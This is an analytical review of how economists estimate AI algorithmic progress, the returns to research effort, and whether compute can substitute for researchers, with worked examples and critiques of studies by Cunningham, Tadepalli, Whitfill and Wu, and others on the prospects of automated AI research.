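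The choice of baseline also changes the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Imagine a developer that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of modern transformer with more compute every year. Its algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Its efficiency relative to a simpler transformer shows no annual growth, because that gain is twofold at every scale.

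These results rest on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and their largest runs were thousands of times smaller than those for which they estimate the gains. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since few researchers have worked on scaling them, while transformers have been studied intensively for years.

### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

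Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what scale-dependent progress does to the residual. In both, they measure capability on a scale that would rise in proportion to compute if A stayed fixed and algorithms worked equally well at every scale. The usual method assumes

C = A·T

so an economist can recover algorithmic efficiency by calculating C/T. The alternative is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

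C = min(A, T)·T

The table follows the second formula. The last column shows what an economist who assumes the first one would report as algorithmic efficiency.

| Situation | A | T | C | C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Compute doubles, algorithms unchanged | 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Algorithms double, compute unchanged | 2,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

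In the second row, the economist reports that algorithms have doubled in efficiency, although nobody has improved them. In the third row, researchers have doubled A, but the economist sees no progress. The residual is correct only when T is larger than A, because the second formula then reduces to the first.

The two formulas can fit the same history but give different forecasts. If compute stops growing, capability keeps rising with A under the first formula but levels off at T² under the second. If the second formula is right, the elasticity of capability to algorithms can't be inferred from its elasticity to compute. Cunningham and colleagues make that inference when they use 6.5 for both. The same problem affects any estimate of how much research effort produced the measured progress.

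Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that C = A·T is wrong, but the experiments were too small to show this conclusively for frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that need less of it, and progress might slow less than the second formula implies.

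Epoch AI has some evidence against the extreme case. In February 2026 it noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks the reason is probably better data. But estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024, so undisclosed compute could still explain some of the improvement.

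## Long-run growth accounting: returns to research effort

Better algorithms come from research, which has its own production function. Economists estimate the returns to research effort by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast developers have increased that effort.

### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard form in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

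dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

This is the research function from the first section, with R for research effort and 1 − β in place of φ. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

The exponent λ sets how much a lab gains straight away from more effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%.

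The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If β is 0, past progress makes no difference, and constant effort produces constant percentage growth.

Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = ln θ + λ·ln R − β·ln A. Each year ln R rises by g_R, the growth rate of research effort, and ln A rises by g_A. So ln g_A changes by λ·g_R − β·g_A. On a steady path the growth rate stays the same, which means this change is zero, and

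r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

This ratio, r, is the return to research effort. It is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort permanently rises by 1%. The growth rates are logarithmic, so tripling in a year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

If a lab's efficiency quadruples each year while its effort doubles, r is 2. That value is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but also with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. A developer deciding whether to hire more researchers this year needs to know λ, which cannot be determined from r alone.

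Whether r is above or below 1 matters for forecasts of automated research. Suppose AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubled the amount of research they could do. Progress would then speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

### Five decades of AI research

In Douglas and Verstyuk, the elasticities of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for researchers describe how the two inputs combine. Their production function has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so it can't be used to estimate r.

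They had no record of the compute that AI researchers used, so they took US private investment in computers, divided it by the price of computing speed, and added up the results over time, allowing for depreciation. This gives the computing capacity of the whole private sector, and they assumed that AI research used a constant share of it. For labour, they counted everyone who worked as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist. They also imposed constant returns to scale.

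They compared the model with AI papers, patents, chess ratings, two standard benchmarks and an index of their own. The index covers 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and rises when a model sets a new record or researchers introduce a new test.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the elasticities from payroll shares, so they fitted only one constant per measure, which sets the height of the curve. The model explains 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and 73% in the index. But a model can fit this well even if its growth rate is wrong. For a series that grows at a constant rate, a model whose growth rate was wrong by about a third would still explain 88% of the variation, and one wrong by about half would explain 73%.

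The growth rates are a better test. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, and computing capacity about every two. With an elasticity of 0.2, the growth in computing capacity alone accounts for all the growth in papers and patents. That leaves none to be explained by growth in the number of researchers, although the model gives researchers four times as much weight as computing. In the last decade, papers and patents usually fell short of the model's predictions.

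The benchmark index doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. That implies a compute elasticity of 0.67 to 0.8 if we ignore growth in the number of researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing rose instead of staying constant. Nvidia's revenue, for example, equalled 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022. If research compute had doubled every six months, as the training compute of leading models did between 2010 and 2022, the same benchmark growth would imply an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.2. The estimate of 0.2 therefore depends on the payroll assumption and the choice of compute series, and five decades of output data do little to confirm it.

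### Estimating the return to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare four ways of estimating the idea production function:

- Dividing the growth rate of output by that of research effort gives r directly, but is reliable only near a steady path or when λ is large.
- Linear regression on the logarithmic equation estimates λ and β separately, but works only if efficiency rises in every period.
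- Maximum likelihood adds random variation to the equation and finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable. It needs plenty of data.
- Bayesian estimation starts from a range of plausible parameters and updates it with the data. It works with very few observations, but the result then depends heavily on the starting range.

They apply these methods to US productivity, the chess program Stockfish, and several other kinds of software for which they have little data.

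The American data cover a long period but reveal little about the returns to research effort. They come from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and maximum likelihood gives 0.25.

The separate exponents are far less certain. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Research input and productivity rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 66 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

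The data do not clearly show that research input affected productivity. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 simulated datasets, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r, the return to research effort, was 17.4 across all the datasets but 0.056 when they kept only those with a positive λ, so the estimate looks precise only if we assume that research input raises productivity.

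The Stockfish estimate converts improvements in the program's chess rating into compute savings, treating a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to halving the compute needed. The model of random variation allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a neural network.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their result for chess alongside later estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and by Ho and Whitfill (2025).

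| Field | Return to research effort, r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

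Software seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

The choice of research input can matter more than these ranges suggest. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, a narrow measure of research input often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. In AI, for example, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Using growth rates that Tadepalli reports, r is about 5.3 if effort means the number of research and engineering staff across the sector, which grows by 23% a year, and 1.3 if it means the number of staff at OpenAI, which grows about 2.3-fold a year. If effort also includes spending on experimental compute, r falls to just under 1. The sector-wide measure makes more sense if ideas spread quickly between companies, and the OpenAI measure if they stay secret.

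### Is AI already accelerating its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues use r to study a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could keep progress accelerating with no more researchers or chips. It could if

r × e × b > 1

where e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and b is the number of ECI points gained when ln A rises by 1.

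If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. With b set at 6.5, e, the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra ECI point, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

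Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

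At 9%, the loop still amplifies progress. If a lab permanently raised its research effort by 10%, its algorithms would eventually become 10% more efficient. This would add 0.62 ECI points, which would raise effort by another 5.5%. Each further round adds less, and algorithmic efficiency ends up about 24% higher instead of 10%.

Few of the numbers in this calculation are direct measurements.

| Term | Value | Basis |
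|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | Estimate for pretraining, from models released up to 2023 |
| Growth in researchers | 3× a year | Top of the measured range for total staff (2–3×) |
| Growth in experimental compute | 3× a year | Assumption, based on 3.3× growth in the total number of AI chips |
| Growth in inference compute for research | left out | No data on its share of spending |
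| ECI points per unit of ln A (b) | 6.5 | Estimate for training compute; assumed equal for algorithms |
| Productivity gain from AI, February 2025 | none | Assumption |
| Productivity gain from AI, 2026 | 4× | Staff survey, very likely too high |
| Steady growth | yes | Assumption |

The shares of spending on researchers and experimental compute are also unknown, but they don't affect the result as long as both inputs grow at the same rate.

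Leaving out inference compute is harder to defend for 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has recently begun to grow faster, the steady-path formula will underestimate r for a while, because algorithmic progress lags behind effort.

The 15% threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and on b. The table shows the threshold for algorithmic progress of threefold and tenfold a year, and for slopes of 6.5 and 4, all of which appeared in the comparisons of released models. In every case, research effort still grows threefold a year.

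| Algorithmic progress per year | Threshold if b = 6.5 | Threshold if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 25% |
| 10× | 7% | 12% |

Only one combination brings the threshold below 9% and reverses the conclusion. It is also the least plausible, because it implies that algorithms alone would add 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic took more than a year to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, with more compute as well as better algorithms.

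The 9% figure is the weaker part of the comparison. The survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and staff reported their own productivity, which is only one part of research effort. If staff account for half the cost of research and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4.4% per ECI point.

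However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why one index of research effort may mislead

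In the formula for r, a 1% rise in research effort has the same effect whether it comes from more researchers, more copies of an AI system or a better AI system. Tadepalli objects that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

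He therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work that each unit of inference compute does on those tasks. Human researchers have to do the remaining tasks, and the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.61. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, research output can never exceed

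L/(1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human researchers would produce alone. When AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute raises output only 5.9-fold.

Suppose the lab's AI systems can supply ten times as much labour as its researchers, but only on half the tasks. Research output is then 4.3 times what the researchers would produce alone. Making the AI systems ten times as efficient raises this to 5.5. Extending them to 90% of tasks instead raises it to 11, and doing both raises it to 68. A single index would show the same tenfold rise in AI labour whether or not the range of tasks widened.

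In Tadepalli's model, each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. He estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86, both in log units. The efficiency growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates, including one of 0.09, with a weight of one sixth, for algorithmic improvements whose benefits don't depend on scale. Dropping that estimate would raise the return to 1.26.

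The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. He also assumes that work follows a Pareto distribution over task length, so each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which he estimates at 60%. After removing the growth in time horizons that came from more training compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

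The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to 30% and the capability return to about 1.4. If human and AI tasks were also perfect complements (σ = 0), the return would fall to about 0.5. Tadepalli considers both changes consistent with the evidence.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, although he warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

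The model leaves out experimental compute. Even with both returns above 1, progress could stall if automated researchers produced ideas faster than the available chips could test them.

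## Firm and project records: can compute replace researchers?

A shortage of chips would stall automated researchers if research compute and research labour are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu published a first estimate of σ for frontier AI developers. In an earlier post, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research and instead used a 2014 study of American manufacturing, which put σ between capital and labour at 0.7.

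The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, strongly affects how much extra labour can raise research effort. If a developer's research compute stays fixed, and compute and labour start with equal weights in the CES function, a thousand times as much labour raises research effort 4.5-fold at σ = 0.7, and no amount can raise it much beyond fivefold. At σ = 2.58, one of the two main estimates by Whitfill and Wu, the same increase in labour raises it 330-fold.

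### How prices reveal σ

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on labour. If K is research compute at price r, and L is labour at wage w, then

(marginal product of K)/(marginal product of L) = r/w

For the CES function, the left-hand side is (γ/(1 − γ))·(K/L)^(−1/σ). Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ·ln(w/r)

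If we plot the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute, the slope is σ. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require measuring research output.

At a hypothetical lab, pay stays constant for several years while the price of an operation falls to a tenth. Headcount grows tenfold and research compute grows 10,000-fold, so compute per researcher grows 1,000-fold. The estimate of σ is ln 1,000/ln 10, or 3, and compute spending per dollar of wages rises 100-fold. If compute per researcher had grown only 3.2-fold, σ would be 0.5, and compute spending per dollar of wages would have fallen by two thirds. When an input gets cheaper and its share of spending still rises, the estimate of σ is above 1.

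### Four developers, 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu applied this method to OpenAI (2016–2024), Google DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Those years give 25 annual records, although the main regressions use 27. Few of the numbers come directly from company accounts.

| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Headcounts from PitchBook, a commercial database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
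| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | A year without a major release matches the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | A ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024 holds for every developer and year |
| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Salary is a constant 40% of total pay |
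| Price of compute | Rental price per operation of the chips each developer probably used | Renting and owning cost about the same |

Each regression includes a separate constant for every developer, so permanent differences between developers don't affect the slope. With total research compute as the input, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu instead use the number of near-frontier-size experiments that the compute could support, σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18).

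A negative σ is impossible in the model, because it would mean that a cost-minimising developer responds to more expensive labour by using fewer experiments per researcher. But the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the fixed-proportions case in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu also report larger standard errors from simulations, 0.66 for compute and 0.42 for experiments, which give rough 95% intervals of 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The interval for experiments just reaches the manufacturing figure.

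They repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives the standard errors in brackets, without the simulated data errors.

| Version | Observations | σ, research compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
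| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The results in the compute column differ more than Whitfill and Wu suggest by calling them qualitatively similar. The σ of 0.89 is below 1, unlike the main estimate, and neither it nor the 1.49 from recent years is statistically distinguishable from 1. The evidence that raw compute is a strong substitute for labour therefore depends on how one calculates the price of compute and on data from before 2020.

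### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

The first regression treats an operation in 2014 and an operation in 2024 as equally useful for research. But a developer preparing to train a much larger model may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore define the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x·K/T

where T is training compute and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If research and training compute are equal, a developer can afford one full-sized experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and it can afford 1,000 of them.

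One experiment now costs r·T/x. Putting this price and quantity into the earlier equation gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T

so the only change to the regression is an extra term for training compute. The hypothetical lab shows why that term matters so much. Suppose its training compute also grew 10,000-fold, in step with its research compute, while x stayed the same.

| Change over the period | Input: compute | Input: frontier experiments |
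|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | ÷10 | ×1,000 |
| Quantity per researcher | ×1,000 | ÷10 |
| Spending relative to wages | ×100 | ×100 |
| Implied σ | 3 | 0.33 |

The lab's spending is identical in both columns, with a growing share going to one input. In the first column that input was getting cheaper, so the lab spent as a buyer does when an input is a good substitute for others. In the second it was getting more expensive, so the lab spent as a buyer does when it can't manage without the input.

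If the necessary size of an experiment grew with the square root of training compute, an assumption halfway between the other two, each experiment would cost ten times as much as before, yet the lab would be running ten times as many per researcher. The implied σ is −1, which is not halfway between the other two estimates. A more likely explanation for this pattern is that research methods changed in favour of compute, which the regression doesn't allow for.

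A more serious problem with the data is that K is always one third of T, so the number of frontier experiments, apart from the constant x, is the same in every row. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make their frontier estimate badly wrong. All the variation in experiments per researcher comes from headcount, so the −0.10 means only that, at a given level of training compute, developers with 1% higher wages relative to compute prices had about 0.1% more staff. It doesn't show how any developer adjusted its experiments.

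This construction also undermines an argument for the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression changes σ drastically, which shouldn't happen if raw compute were the right input. But they calculated research compute from training compute. Even if a developer's true research compute had stayed flat, their estimate of it would have risen with its training compute, and the training compute term would have picked up that rise.

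Correcting the ratio could change both estimates. If the hypothetical lab's research compute had grown 1,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, σ would be 2 for compute and 0.67 for experiments.

### Do useful experiments have to grow with the frontier?

The choice between compute and researchers depends on whether researchers can learn from small runs what works in a huge model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about ever larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and further research could improve the extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, also treat the question as open.

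Whether a small run is enough to judge an idea probably depends on the idea. It would have been enough for the later changes to transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but it would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage over older designs. Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed that a small run could also have led researchers to choose the wrong reinforcement-learning method.

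Better extrapolation would raise x in the formula. If x grew in proportion to training compute, the number of operations needed for an informative experiment would stay constant, and raw compute would be the right input. Whitfill and Wu assume that x is constant. An AI system unusually good at designing small, informative experiments would break that assumption when the estimate mattered most.

### What σ implies for automated research

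Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI systems become perfect substitutes for human researchers, with each copy using c units of compute. A developer with inference compute M can run A·M/c copies, so better algorithms (a higher A) give it more researchers. With the number of chips fixed, the condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating depends on σ. In the research function from the first section, the exponent φ sets how past progress affects further progress, and the exponent λ sets how much parallel work helps.

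| σ | Condition | Left-hand side if φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 | 0.8 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4 |

When σ is above 1, the return to research effort, r, must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, the same condition as in the last section. With these exponents r is 1.33, but progress accelerates only if compute and labour are substitutes. If they are complements, φ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for explosive progress.

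One objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. If doubling A doubles what a developer gets from compute in both uses, the two inputs grow together and neither becomes a bottleneck. The condition is then φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu accepted this in an online discussion of their draft. However, the objection requires efficiency to rise at similar rates for both uses. Experiments consist largely of training, while AI labour consists of running finished models, so experiments could still become the bottleneck if training efficiency improved more slowly.

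The objection also changes the estimate. Suppose algorithms at the hypothetical lab became 100 times as efficient over the period. Effective compute per researcher then grew 100,000-fold while its price relative to wages fell 1,000-fold, which lowers the estimate of σ from 3 to about 1.7. The frontier estimate doesn't change, because the efficiency gain also raises the effective size of the frontier run. A developer could avoid that increase by keeping its frontier models at a fixed level of capability and using better algorithms to make each experiment cheaper.

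### Objections to the price data

The slope equals σ only if developers hold the cheapest mix of inputs at each year's prices. Critics doubt that they do in such a fast-growing industry. Large buyers of chips get discounts, and recruiting costs rise when a company tries to triple its staff in a year. Suppose the hypothetical lab wanted 20 times as many researchers but could hire only ten times as many. It would have chosen 500 times as much compute per researcher, so the true σ would be 2.7 instead of 3. Whitfill and Wu agreed in the same discussion that non-linear costs could bias their estimates, and suggested controlling for past headcount. That would help with slow hiring but not with chip discounts.

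Decisions about compute also take effect with a delay. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the rental price in a given year may have had little influence on the decisions that determined that year's compute.

The wage data are sparse, and errors in them can change the estimate of σ substantially. Press figures for 2024 put salaries at 14% of OpenAI's combined spending on salaries and stock, far below the assumed 40%. If the hypothetical lab's salary share fell from 40% to 14% while salaries stayed flat, its total pay nearly tripled, and the estimate of σ drops from 3 to about 2.

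Another critic noted that the calculation implies OpenAI's research compute was worth only about $30 million, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that the size of the gap doesn't matter, because if their figures are too low by a constant multiple, or by one that varies independently of the other variables in the regression, only the constant term changes. This is correct, but the multiple probably met neither condition. Developers went from training occasional research models to running large commercial programmes, and wages, chip prices and training budgets all changed over the same decade.

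A different criticism is that low values of σ don't fit the historical record. By one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. At σ = 0.7, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher should have cut compute spending relative to wages about fiftyfold. Yet compute now makes up at least half of Anthropic's spending on research, development and administration. This is good evidence against a low σ for raw compute, provided that research methods didn't shift towards compute. It is much weaker evidence against a low σ for frontier experiments, because the number of those may hardly have grown.

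Critics test the frontier version by imagining a developer with OpenAI's chips but mediocre researchers who think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's. Under strong complementarity, more compute would barely help this developer, because its staff couldn't design enough experiments to use the chips it already had. But it could still run its experiments at larger scale or let software search through thousands of model designs, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed, very low σ.

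Both regressions also treat all employees as interchangeable. Hiring more people of ordinary ability may not make up for a lack of experiments, but a researcher who chooses better experiments might. Developers could never buy much of this skill, so their past spending provides little evidence about its effect.

Automated research would also lie far outside the data. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while frontier developers now employ thousands of people. Even a perfect estimate of σ for the years up to 2024 would apply to automated research only if σ stayed the same with a labour force about a thousand times larger.

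### Earlier evidence from computer vision projects

Project records let a researcher compare each project's inputs directly with its result, without needing wages or chip prices. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected data on 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. The models classified images or located objects in them, and were tested on two standard benchmarks. Their training compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

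They measured each project's output as its improvement over the models that contemporary papers used as baselines. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, they used the change in log-odds. For example, an increase from 80% to 84% counts as 0.27, and one from 95% to 96%, which also removes a fifth of the errors, counts as 0.23.

To measure labour, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to compress the authors' publication records, grants and institutions into the single score that best predicted a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference. On papers not used in training, the score explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

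| Task | Models | Compute elasticity | Human capital elasticity | Implied compute share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 136 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

The ranges come from versions with and without a time trend. The last column is the compute elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities, which is the share of spending that a cost-minimising lab would put into compute if σ is 1. Capital usually made up 3% to 20% of spending in American science and engineering research.

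To test whether σ is 1, Besiroglu and colleagues used a translog regression, a flexible form that approximates a CES function when σ is near 1:

ln g = constant + β·ln C + γ·ln S + ½·ρ·β·γ·(ln S − ln C)²

Here g is the improvement, C is compute, S is the human capital score, and β and γ are their elasticities. As before, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If the squared term has no effect, ρ is 0 and the function is Cobb-Douglas. A positive effect means σ is above 1, and a negative effect means it is below 1. Re-estimating the equation on 10,000 random resamples of the data gave values of σ clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. The printed formula is exact only when β and γ sum to 1. In the combined sample they sum to less than 0.5, and correcting for this would bring σ even closer to 1.

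This is less informative than it looks. The human capital score has no natural unit, so the choice of scale is arbitrary. Squaring every team's score would halve its elasticity, which would raise the implied compute share for both tasks together from 34% to 51% and could change σ. Compute also varied so widely that the squared term may mostly measure whether returns to compute change at very low or high levels, rather than whether compute can replace people.

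The compute figures cover only the final training run and omit the trial runs in which researchers test ideas. A team that trained a larger version of an existing design would therefore record an improvement even if it had discovered nothing, so the compute elasticity mixes the returns to training with the returns to research. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that omitting the trial runs does not distort the estimate if they are a constant fraction of total compute, but that variation in the fraction would add noise and bias the elasticity downwards.

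The study also describes a field that worked very differently from frontier AI development today. It assumes that every team could build on the same published knowledge, which was reasonable for academic vision research but is not for companies that keep their best methods secret. People also did the research in that field themselves. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that, by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The developer data end in 2024, so neither set of records shows how developers trade compute for labour when AI systems, which themselves need compute, do some of the labour.

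## Why observed data rarely identify the returns to each input

Longer and more accurate records would solve some of these problems, but not the most basic one, which is that developers choose their own inputs for reasons that also affect their output. Economists who study farms and factories have struggled with this problem for 80 years, usually with data on far more firms than the AI industry has.

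### Better ideas attract more compute

In logarithms, the Cobb-Douglas function is

ln Y = constant + a·ln K + b·ln L + ω + ε

where K is compute, L is labour, and a and b are their elasticities. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, use the last two terms to separate what a firm knows from what it can't foresee. For an AI developer, ω might be a promising training method, and ε might be an unexpected hardware failure. An outside economist sees neither. A developer with a high ω gets more from every chip, so it buys more chips, and a regression then attributes some of the effect of its ideas to its compute. Economists call this simultaneity, and have known about it since Marschak and Andrews (1944) described it in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*.

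If compute is the only input that varies, the regression gives

estimated a = true a + Cov(ln K, ω)/Var(ln K)

The covariance measures how closely compute and ideas move together, and the variance measures how much compute differs between developers.

Suppose the true elasticity of output with respect to compute is 0.2, and every developer sells its output at the same fixed price and buys compute until the last dollar spent adds one dollar of revenue. A developer whose ideas double the output from any amount of compute will buy 2.4 times as much compute as one without those ideas, and produce 2.4 times as much output. Comparing the two gives an estimated elasticity of 1, even though the extra compute raised output by only 19%.

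Differences in the price of compute reduce the bias, because some developers then buy more compute for reasons unrelated to their ideas. In this example the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8s, where s is the share of the variation in ln K that comes from ideas. The estimate is 0.6 when s is 0.5 and 0.28 when s is 0.1.

With two inputs, the bias can go the other way. Suppose the true elasticities are 0.2 for compute and 0.6 for labour. Contracts fix each developer's compute in advance, but developers can still adjust their staff to suit their ideas, and they all pay the same wages. Payroll will then be 60% of revenue at every developer, so output is exactly proportional to staff. The regression gives an elasticity of 1 for labour and 0 for compute.

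The direction of the bias therefore depends on how developers make decisions. In the computer vision projects that Besiroglu and colleagues studied, a team with a promising idea could probably get more chip time, which would inflate the estimated compute elasticity. But a developer that can't get chips has more reason to look for efficient algorithms. If that response is common, the developers with the least compute will have some of the best methods, and the estimate will be too low.

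### Inputs that grow together

Suppose compute, staff and output all triple every year. Elasticities of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for staff fit this history exactly, because 3^0.2 × 3^0.8 = 3. So does any other pair that sums to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The data determine only the sum of the elasticities, and only if nothing else raised output. If free outside knowledge raised output 1.5-fold a year, the sum would be 0.63 instead of 1.

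Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both grow about threefold a year. When two inputs grow together like this, they are collinear, and researchers can't tell from the data which one mattered more.

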